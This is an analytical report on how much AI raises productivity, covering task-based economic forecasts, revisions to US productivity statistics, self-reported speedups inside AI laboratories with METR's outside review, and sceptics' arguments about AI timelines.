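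The theorem also assumes that workers use the time they save for work of normal value. If they spend half of it idle, the gain in output is half as large. In the Danish survey, most chatbot users said they used the time for other work, but that work may be worth less than the work it replaces, as with the researcher's dashboard.

Prices and demand can raise or lower the result. If a teacher spends 10 of her 40 hours on lesson plans and AI makes planning five times as fast, she can finish her old week's work in 32 hours, so her output per hour is 40 / 32 = 1.25 times what it was. Or she can keep planning for 10 hours and produce five times as many plans. Anthropic's logarithmic formula values that week at 5^0.25, or about 1.5 times the old one, but a school has little use for five plans per lesson.

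Anthropic's January report therefore tried other values for the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between the tasks in a job. The main estimate uses σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives exactly the 1.25 in the teacher's case, and the forecast for the country drops to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year. Also allowing for failures lowers it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At σ = 1.5, where workers can profitably shift towards the tasks AI does best, the forecast rises to between 2.2 and 2.6.

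The same thing happens between industries, where economists call it Baumol's growth disease. When an industry becomes far more productive, its prices fall, and people may spend a smaller share of their income on its products. Industries with slower productivity growth then make up more of the economy. Filippucci and colleagues give the example of American makers of computers and electronics, whose total factor productivity rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007 while their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. If AI mainly speeds up finance, software and professional services, and demand for those is limited, the economy loses part of the gain in the same way. The loss would be smaller if the gains were spread across more of the economy, which is why one of their scenarios adds robots that do physical work.

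Total factor productivity by definition excludes the effect of extra investment. When AI makes a business more productive, buying more equipment becomes worthwhile, which raises output per worker further. If capital grows in step with output, the gain in labour productivity equals the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. With Acemoglu's figures, a 0.66% gain divided by a labour share of 0.57 gives about 1.2% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his GDP forecast as 1.1 to 1.6%, so his higher figure allows for still more investment. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation* summarises work by Haskel that instead projects AI's contribution from recent trends in spending on software, data and similar assets. The projected contribution to labour productivity growth is up to 1 percentage point a year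 in the US and about 0.3 in Europe.

A sum over existing tasks leaves out new products and new kinds of work, which would normally raise the gain. Acemoglu doesn't deny this. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he starts with four ways AI could raise productivity, but his estimate covers only automating tasks and helping people with the ones they keep. He told MIT that nobody yet knows where the new tasks will come from. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that Acemoglu also warns that some of them could have negative social value, in which case GDP might rise without people being better off.

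Reorganising work could raise productivity more than saving time on any single task, but the gains would come slowly. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. The gains came in the 1910s, once small electric motors let factories put each machine where it was most useful. That made the assembly line possible, about thirty years after the invention. A study of how much an electric motor saved in the old layout would have missed most of the gain. Aghion and Bunel also forecast AI's effect by analogy with past technologies, which includes the effects of reorganisation without listing each change. If AI matches the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and if it matches that of computers in the US from the mid-1990s, it will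 add 0.8. A sceptic would dispute the assumption that AI is comparable to these technologies. Aghion and Bunel also warn that the technology companies that already control data and computing power could keep newcomers out, which would lower the gain.

The most important omission could be research. Faster work on existing tasks raises the level of output, but the extra growth stops once everyone has adopted the tools. Faster discovery could raise the growth rate permanently. An additional 0.3 percentage points of growth a year would raise output by only 3% after ten years but by 16% after fifty. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, call the 0.68 estimate a lower bound for this reason. No one knows how large the effect will be, since discovery also involves slow steps. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. Carollo,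 Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, write that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. They expect large and lasting effects on productivity, though they find only small ones in the economy so far.

### Forecasts that hold AI's ability fixed

All of these task-based estimates also hold AI's ability more or less constant for a decade. Acemoglu's 27% comes from experiments with the chatbots of the early 2020s. Filippucci and colleagues study what current AI, with a few added abilities, would do if it spread. Anthropic assumes that models will be no better in ten years, but says that it doesn't believe this and that its estimate isn't a prediction. Aghion and Bunel let AI become cheaper but not more capable.

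Citing 0.66% as evidence that AI won't transform the economy is therefore circular. Someone who expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2030 would already reject the 19.9% and the 27% used to calculate it, so the result gives them no new reason to change their mind. The estimate does show that AI of roughly today's ability would be far from transformative if it spread at the pace of earlier technologies. Even Anthropic's unadjusted estimate of 1.8 percentage points would only double recent growth in US labour productivity.

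The formula is a rule for small changes, so it is poorly suited to describing a transformation. If exposure, adoption and the saving on labour are all set to 100%, so that no task needs any human work, Acemoglu's version gives a gain of 57%. That would be a large gain for a decade, but it is far too small for an economy that can produce everything without workers.

Jones and Tonetti explain that estimates based on a fixed level of ability miss the gains from later improvement. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the costs are equal, so it saves nothing at first. The savings come afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In past automation, they find that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster. If a task costs the same either way today, a trial would find no saving, but at that rate the task would be about 39% cheaper for a machine than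 for a person in ten years.

Acemoglu does give one argument that bears on future AI. He thinks the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, and that much of what remains is hard. In the hard tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success for an AI system to learn from. For example, a manager who closes a shop may never find out whether it was the right decision. Accounting for hard tasks lowered the forecast in the first version of the paper from 0.71% to under 0.55%. The forecast would fall by that much if, for example, 30% of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on it as on the rest.

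Anthropic's January data only partly support this. Among businesses' automated requests, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person less than an hour, but on roughly 45% of those that take five hours or more. But AI sped up work requiring a university education by a factor of 12, compared with 9 for work requiring only high school. Success on Claude.ai was only a few percentage points lower for the university-level work, so that work still gained more after allowing for failures. However, people chose these tasks because they expected Claude to handle them. Years of schooling also don't measure what Acemoglu means by hard, since tax calculations, for example, take training but have answers that are easy to check.

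METR's blind review of AI-written code bears more directly on Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, because whether code suits a project depends on context and no simple test measures it. Maintainers often rejected code that had passed the tests, which is evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 produced smaller gains on hard tasks. Acemoglu's forecast for the decade will hold only if gains on those tasks remain smaller as models improve.

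## Reading the national productivity statistics

Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years, so economists can begin to compare forecasts of its effect with actual growth. In the third quarter of 2026, US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That equals the average rate since 1947 in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

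### What statisticians measure

The headline labour productivity figure covers the nonfarm business sector, about 76% of the US economy. It leaves out government, nonprofit organisations and households, so it doesn't change if a public school teacher uses AI to halve her planning time.

BLS takes most of its data on hours from a monthly survey of employers, subtracts paid leave and adds an estimate of off-the-clock work. To measure output, statisticians have to remove the effect of price changes. If a software program becomes more useful at the same price and they miss the improvement, they undercount output.

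Total factor productivity also requires an estimate of capital. Ignoring changes in workers' skills,

growth in total factor productivity ≈ growth in output per hour − capital's share × growth in capital per hour.

Labour received 53% of output in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47% for capital. If output per hour grows by 2.1% and capital per hour by 2%, total factor productivity grows by 2.1 − 0.47 × 2, or about 1.2%. The other 0.9 points come from extra equipment and buildings. Separating the two matters during an investment boom, because new data centres add to capital per hour whether or not the AI they run helps anyone. Total factor productivity is also calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in the figures for output, hours or capital.

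### Noise and revisions

In the four quarters of 2025, US output per hour changed at annual rates of −0.9%, 4.2%, 5.2% and 1.6%. The 5.2% rate means output per hour rose by about 1.3% in that quarter. Technology doesn't improve that erratically. Firms tend to keep their staff through a brief dip in sales, so output per hour falls, then rebounds when sales recover.

The estimates also change after publication. Marketplace (2025) reported growth of 2.7% for 2024, which BLS has since raised to 3.0%. The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell by a full point at its first revision (Trading Economics, *United States Nonfarm Productivity QoQ*) and has fallen further since.

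| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025, annual rate | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025, change on a year earlier | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Some revisions to measured productivity come entirely from changes in estimated hours worked. In March 2026, BLS lowered its estimate of hours for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

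### How large a gain would show up?

Suppose 10% of working hours involve AI, and people produce 20% more in those hours than they would have without it. If those hours are worth as much as any others, total output per hour rises by 0.10 × 20% = 2%. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth.

Annual productivity growth varies by more than the 0.67-point gain from AI. It fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, although AI use was rising. If annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, about the size of that fall, the average over three years has a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58 points. The gain from AI is then barely larger than one standard error. It would have to continue at the same pace for (2 / 0.67)², or about 9 years, to reach two, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

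| Hours involving AI | Extra output in those hours | Total gain | Added growth per year over three years | Years to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 1.2% | 0.4 points | 25 |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.7 points | 9 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 1.6 points | 2 |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 4.8 points | 1 |

The 6% in the top row is realistic. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish article about an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that just under 6% of US working hours involve AI and that AI has so far added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth.

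The table overstates how easily a gain could be detected, because it assumes that economists know what growth would have been without AI. National figures are nearly useless for telling a small gain from none, but they are much better evidence against a large one. If AI had raised output per hour by 15% over the past three years, productivity growth would probably have been around 7% a year, and no plausible revision would raise the measured 2 or 3% to that level.

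### Brynjolfsson's early sign

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that productivity gains from AI had started to appear. Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*, quotes his main evidence. Revised data had removed about 403,000 jobs from US payroll growth, yet by Brynjolfsson's figure the economy still grew 3.7% in the fourth quarter. He estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025. According to The Decoder, he compared this with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade and concluded that the US was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The Decoder also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

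Brynjolfsson's numbers soon looked too high. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) reports that the official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth, released on 20 February, was 1.4%, held down partly by a government shutdown. BLS now puts productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%. But Brynjolfsson was right that the missing jobs would raise measured productivity, and the pattern he described has continued. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.5% and hours by only 0.2%.

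Brynjolfsson also has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, an economist who is more pessimistic about growth. According to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8% over the 2020s. It has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, so he would lose only if growth dropped to about 1% for the rest of the decade. A win wouldn't show that AI caused the growth, since the average includes almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

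### Other reasons for the pickup

Whether productivity growth has picked up depends on the comparison period. The 2.2% rate is well above the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but about the same as the average since 1947.

Carollo and colleagues conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper that the recent rise mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, whose effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They published the paper on 12 November 2026 but had completed most of the analysis in June. The newer figures give little reason to change the conclusion, because growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.1%, no faster than before.

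The arithmetic also supports them. Output per hour has grown 0.7 points a year faster than in 2007–19 for almost seven years, which has left it nearly 5% higher than it would otherwise be. The 2% gain in the example above would explain less than half of that difference, and the 1.2% gain about a quarter. The best recent year for productivity growth was 2024, when businesses reported far less AI use in surveys than they do now.

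Carollo and colleagues still expect large effects later, because they see AI as a *general-purpose technology*, which can add to growth for years. Such a technology spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to many related inventions. The researchers think most of the change in the labour market is still to come, and that productivity growth may rise further as firms build more data centres and workers learn to use AI better. Their small estimate of the current effect therefore supports only the second premise of the sceptical argument, that measured gains are modest. They reject the inference that future gains will also be small.

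AI may also have raised output per hour without helping anyone work faster, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP. According to Mint, Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centres and related investment, although such estimates don't subtract imported chips. Research from the San Francisco Fed found productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of this investment.

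A change in who is working can also raise measured productivity. Suppose 90 workers each produce $60 worth of goods an hour and another 10 each produce $30 worth, for an average of $57. If two of the less productive workers leave, the average rises to about $57.55. That is a gain of about 1%, though no worker produces more per hour than before. Mint suggests that tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming and construction, and a sharp fall in temporary employment may have had this effect. It adds that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so the gap that impressed Brynjolfsson isn't rare.

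Britain has had a similar pickup. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, a Financial Times column from early 2026, Soumaya Keynes describes strong growth in labour productivity in both countries but thinks there are easier explanations than AI. A higher British minimum wage may have eliminated low-paid jobs, which would raise average productivity as in the example. In the US, uncertainty about tariffs may have made companies reluctant to hire.

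### Looking industry by industry

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased more in industries that use AI more. Comparing industries filters out the effects of causes that affect them all equally. There is some evidence of the predicted pattern. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in that sector, which includes software and telecommunications, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

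Keynes describes a broader comparison that the same bank published. Its economists asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its 2015–19 trend. Industries with larger reported savings had sped up more. Subtracting the earlier trend accounts for the possibility that AI spread first in industries that were already growing fast. It doesn't rule out other causes of the speedup, such as a shift to cloud computing or a recovery from the pandemic. The time savings are also self-reported.

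Productivity in the information sector is also harder to interpret because the sector includes companies that sell AI as well as companies that use it. Carollo and colleagues find that the makers of AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. When an AI company's sales multiply while its staff grows slowly, the sector's productivity rises, even if the company's customers gain nothing from the product.

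*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, also finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI. But AI adoption explains little of the national pickup, most of which comes from a small set of industries. The US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a staff paper from the agency that compiles the accounts, estimates AI's effect indirectly. In its main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

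In March 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts also found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Both findings can be true if those uses make up a small share of the economy.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a theory of why national productivity figures might look poor just before a large gain. To make good use of a major technology, firms have to redesign their processes, retrain staff and build new business models. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this but don't count most of the result as output, so measured productivity dips. It then rises once the new way of working increases output, forming a J-shaped curve.

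Productivity statistics can understate progress while a company invests in adopting AI and overstate it afterwards. For example, an insurer might have 100 staff who each handle 10 claims a day. For a year, ten of them work out how to reorganise the company around AI while the other 90 handle 900 claims a day. Measured productivity falls by 10% because the reorganisation work, though valuable, isn't counted as output. The next year, all 100 return to claims and handle 12 a day each. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 900 claims a day to 1,200, but the true improvement over the old system is 20%.

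The dip can't hide a gain larger than the uncounted investment. Firms across the country would have to put an extra 2% of output into reorganising to hide a 2% gain completely. Hiding a 20% gain would take an extra 20%, and people would notice that much reorganising in other ways. The J-curve is therefore a reasonable explanation for why the statistics don't show a gain of a point or two, but a poor explanation for why they don't show a transformation.

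The J-curve theory also requires firms to be reorganising, and the San Francisco Fed analysis that Realtid describes finds few signs of reorganisation on the scale earlier technologies needed. If firms have hardly begun, uncounted investment can't explain the small gains so far, and the growth of 2025 can't be the return on that investment. The theory is hard to test on national totals alone, because it can explain a bad year as the bottom of the curve and a good year as the start of the upswing. Directly measuring the hours that firms spend on redesign and training would test it better.

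Optimists and sceptics both appeal to the history of computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* recounts that a productivity boom then began in 1995. San Francisco Fed researchers think the present may resemble the mid-1990s, in which case people will recognise an AI boom only in hindsight. Sceptics can reply that computers took decades to change business, and that the boom was modest when it came. Marketplace described the 2.7% productivity growth then reported for 2024 as approaching the rates of the 1990s. A repeat of that boom would therefore raise growth to about a percentage point above its long-run average, which is far less than most people mean by transformation.

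## Productivity inside the AI laboratories

If AI doubled the productivity of every researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, national statistics would hardly change, because the two companies employ so few people. Yet the gain could affect when transformative AI arrives more than a similar gain across thousands of ordinary firms, because faster AI researchers may produce the next AI system sooner, and that system may speed up the researchers again. In the extreme case, known as *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

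Nearly all the public evidence on these gains is self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The companies' incentives are mixed. Impressive figures appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026. But a large acceleration could trigger obligations under Anthropic's own safety policy.

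### What the companies count

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About 4 times | Median of 130 research staff's own estimates of their output, compared with having no AI |
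| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work |

The first three figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, articles reported that it already did so at Anthropic, but Redwood Research doubted this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. In January a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only production code.

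Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% would still be about 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024, yet engineers are unlikely to be typing more than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes code generated by other software and some of Claude's code that it fails to label.

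Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, using a scale developed by Epoch AI and described by Raj in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so overly generous ratings could inflate the result. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't measure how much sooner the work was finished.

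OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, but it means that the success rate includes tasks completed with human help.

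OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July, but in September Ramez Naam read its chart as flat. The company's October figures fit a rising trend better, since they show agents completing twice the share of two-to-four-hour tasks without help that they had in March. In both series, OpenAI itself sorted the real tasks and their outcomes, and the earlier series excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

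### From code to research progress

Writing code is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, wait for them to run on expensive chips and interpret the results. The following example uses invented numbers because neither company has published a breakdown of its researchers' time.

Without AI, a research project takes 100 hours: 30 writing and checking code, 40 waiting for experiments, and 30 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI then takes over nearly all the coding and makes that part five times as fast.

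| | No AI | AI writes the code | AI also halves the time for judgment | AI also prevents a quarter of the running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking code | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Running experiments | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Deciding and interpreting | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total hours | 100 | 76 | 61 | 51 |
| Pace of research | 1 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.96 |

AI could write 90% of the code in each of the last three columns, though the gain in pace ranges from 32% to 96%. It could also write 90% of the code with no gain in pace, if the researcher spent the full 30 hours instructing the model and correcting its code. If coding took no time and the other 70 hours of work stayed the same, the pace would rise only to 100 / 70, or 1.43 times the original.

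Under *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic says it has already reached this limit because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It now has Claude check every proposed change for defects. In a retrospective test, such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

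A researcher can use those 40 hours to start a second project while the first one runs. Her output rises further if the laboratory has spare chips. Otherwise, her second project delays somebody else's experiment, and the laboratory gains only to the extent that her experiment is better than the one it delays.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that spare chips are rare. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using more for other models. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so AI alone doesn't explain the record.

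AI can also save computing power, as in the last column of the table, where it spots faulty experiments before they run. It may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Anthropic gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves.

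### How much judgment AI can supply

There is less evidence on judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with that record might give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but she would do worse if she always followed its suggestions.

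Anthropic also had a group of agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

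Anthropic argues that AI's missing judgment may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only set directions, each person can steer far more work. This argument seems right for problems with a clear score, but it is less persuasive where a bad choice of problem wastes weeks of computing. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what agents write.

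### Why staff report much larger gains

In its March poll, Anthropic asked staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. (In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The work was done much faster, but how much value it added is unknown.) Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below 4 times.

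Anthropic's earlier polls were much weaker. METR notes that those in the reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and wording and the inaccuracy of people's answers to such questions.

The 12-fold gain that staff reported in October was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be real if the 12-fold gain applied to about 55% of the process and the rest took as long as before. The total time would then be 0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.5 of the original. The gap between the two figures could be explained equally well if staff exaggerated their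 gains, and the poll results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Has the pace of AI progress doubled?

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and capability report published with the model) found no sustained doubling of the company's pace attributable to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times.

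METR's assessment, published on 5 November, comes closest to an outside check. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw scores for unreleased models. They judged from the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Infobae reports that the estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer, unreleased models.

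METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 0.8 of the original pace, a speedup of 1.8 times from AI alone. METR's doubling therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding, which concerned only the part due to AI. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times, so the speedup from AI could be below or above two.

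METR thinks Anthropic played down the acceleration. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has since crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

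The estimate of a twofold speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate from benchmarks ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The figures may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI may be improving faster than on the rest of research.

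METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute could still have supplied much of the progress both before and after October 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial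 acceleration, which makes wishful interpretation less of a worry.

### When a speedup feeds itself

A laboratory can double its pace once without starting a runaway process. What matters is whether each new model speeds up research by more than the next improvement grows harder to find. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation needs 1.4 times as much research as the one before. If each also makes the laboratory 1.25 times as fast, the next generation takes 12 × 1.4 / 1.25 ≈ 13.4 months and the one after that about 15. AI is helping a great deal, and progress still slows down. If each generation instead makes the laboratory 1.6 times as fast, the intervals shrink to 10.5 and then 9.2 months. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out growth in staff and computing power.)

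Cunningham and co-authors judged in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's later estimate doesn't overturn that judgment, because it compares the average pace in two periods rather than measuring how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next. METR's researchers saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold up progress over the following 12 months. But they said they had little confidence in this conclusion, and that their understanding of those obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

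## What small gains do and do not imply for timelines

Careful studies outside the AI laboratories have mostly found modest gains so far, which supports the second premise of the sceptical argument fairly well. The first premise, that skilled users would already gain a lot if transformative AI were near, is harder to defend. Some sceptics rely heavily on it, while others reach long timelines without it.

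### Sceptics who expect slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but not soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay of the same name, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will unfold over decades, and he divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI. Next, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

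In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) infer that AI changes the economy only once people deploy it, and that deployment depends on habits, institutions and rules that a better model doesn't change. Economic change would therefore be slow even if AI's abilities kept improving fast. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it up. In competitive fields such as law, faster work may only feed an arms race, since neither client is better off if lawyers on both sides can file twice as many motions.

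They report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change removed that barrier without users having to learn anything. Their medical example fits the thesis better, because the share of American doctors who asked AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

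Narayanan and Kapoor accept the sceptical conclusion without relying on the first premise, so small gains in a trial are hardly evidence for their view. After GPT-5 disappointed many people, they warned readers not to adopt their position for that reason, and said a breakthrough shouldn't be a reason to reject it either. By the same logic, the slowdown METR measured doesn't support their view, and a trial in which experts worked five times as fast wouldn't refute it. They need evidence about adoption, such as the survey in which executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

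### Sceptics who doubt AI's abilities

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI is reliable enough to replace workers. He objects that METR's headline time horizons require a model to succeed only half the time. A worker who failed at half of her tasks would soon lose her job, so longer time horizons at that success rate don't imply that AI is about to replace anyone. If AI is that unreliable, we would expect small productivity gains, because people have to check all of its work.

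Acemoglu doubts that AI will help as much with hard tasks as it did with the easy ones in early experiments. In his view, even a large gain in a trial of easy tasks would be weak evidence of how much AI will help with hard ones.

The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues for a longer timeline on the grounds that the writer saw no sign of AI reshaping the world and did not find chatbots particularly useful. If AI that could do any intellectual task were close, the writer would have expected to find it more useful each year, and hadn't. This is the argument from small productivity gains, based on one person's experience. In the same discussion, a commenter from another field reported that AI now did 50 to 80% of what new hires used to do. The writer has since added a note dated 2026 that reads, "It looks like I was wrong!"

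Another forum commenter contrasted METR's two best-known results. The time-horizon chart seems to suggest that programming will be automated, while in the 2025 trial AI slowed people down even though they believed it was helping. The commenter thinks people generalize too easily from success on a few benchmark tasks to success in software engineering generally, and from there to everything people do. METR's trial is a fair test of the first generalization, which did not hold in early 2025. That doesn't make the chart wrong, since it never measured the time people spend instructing a model and repairing its work.

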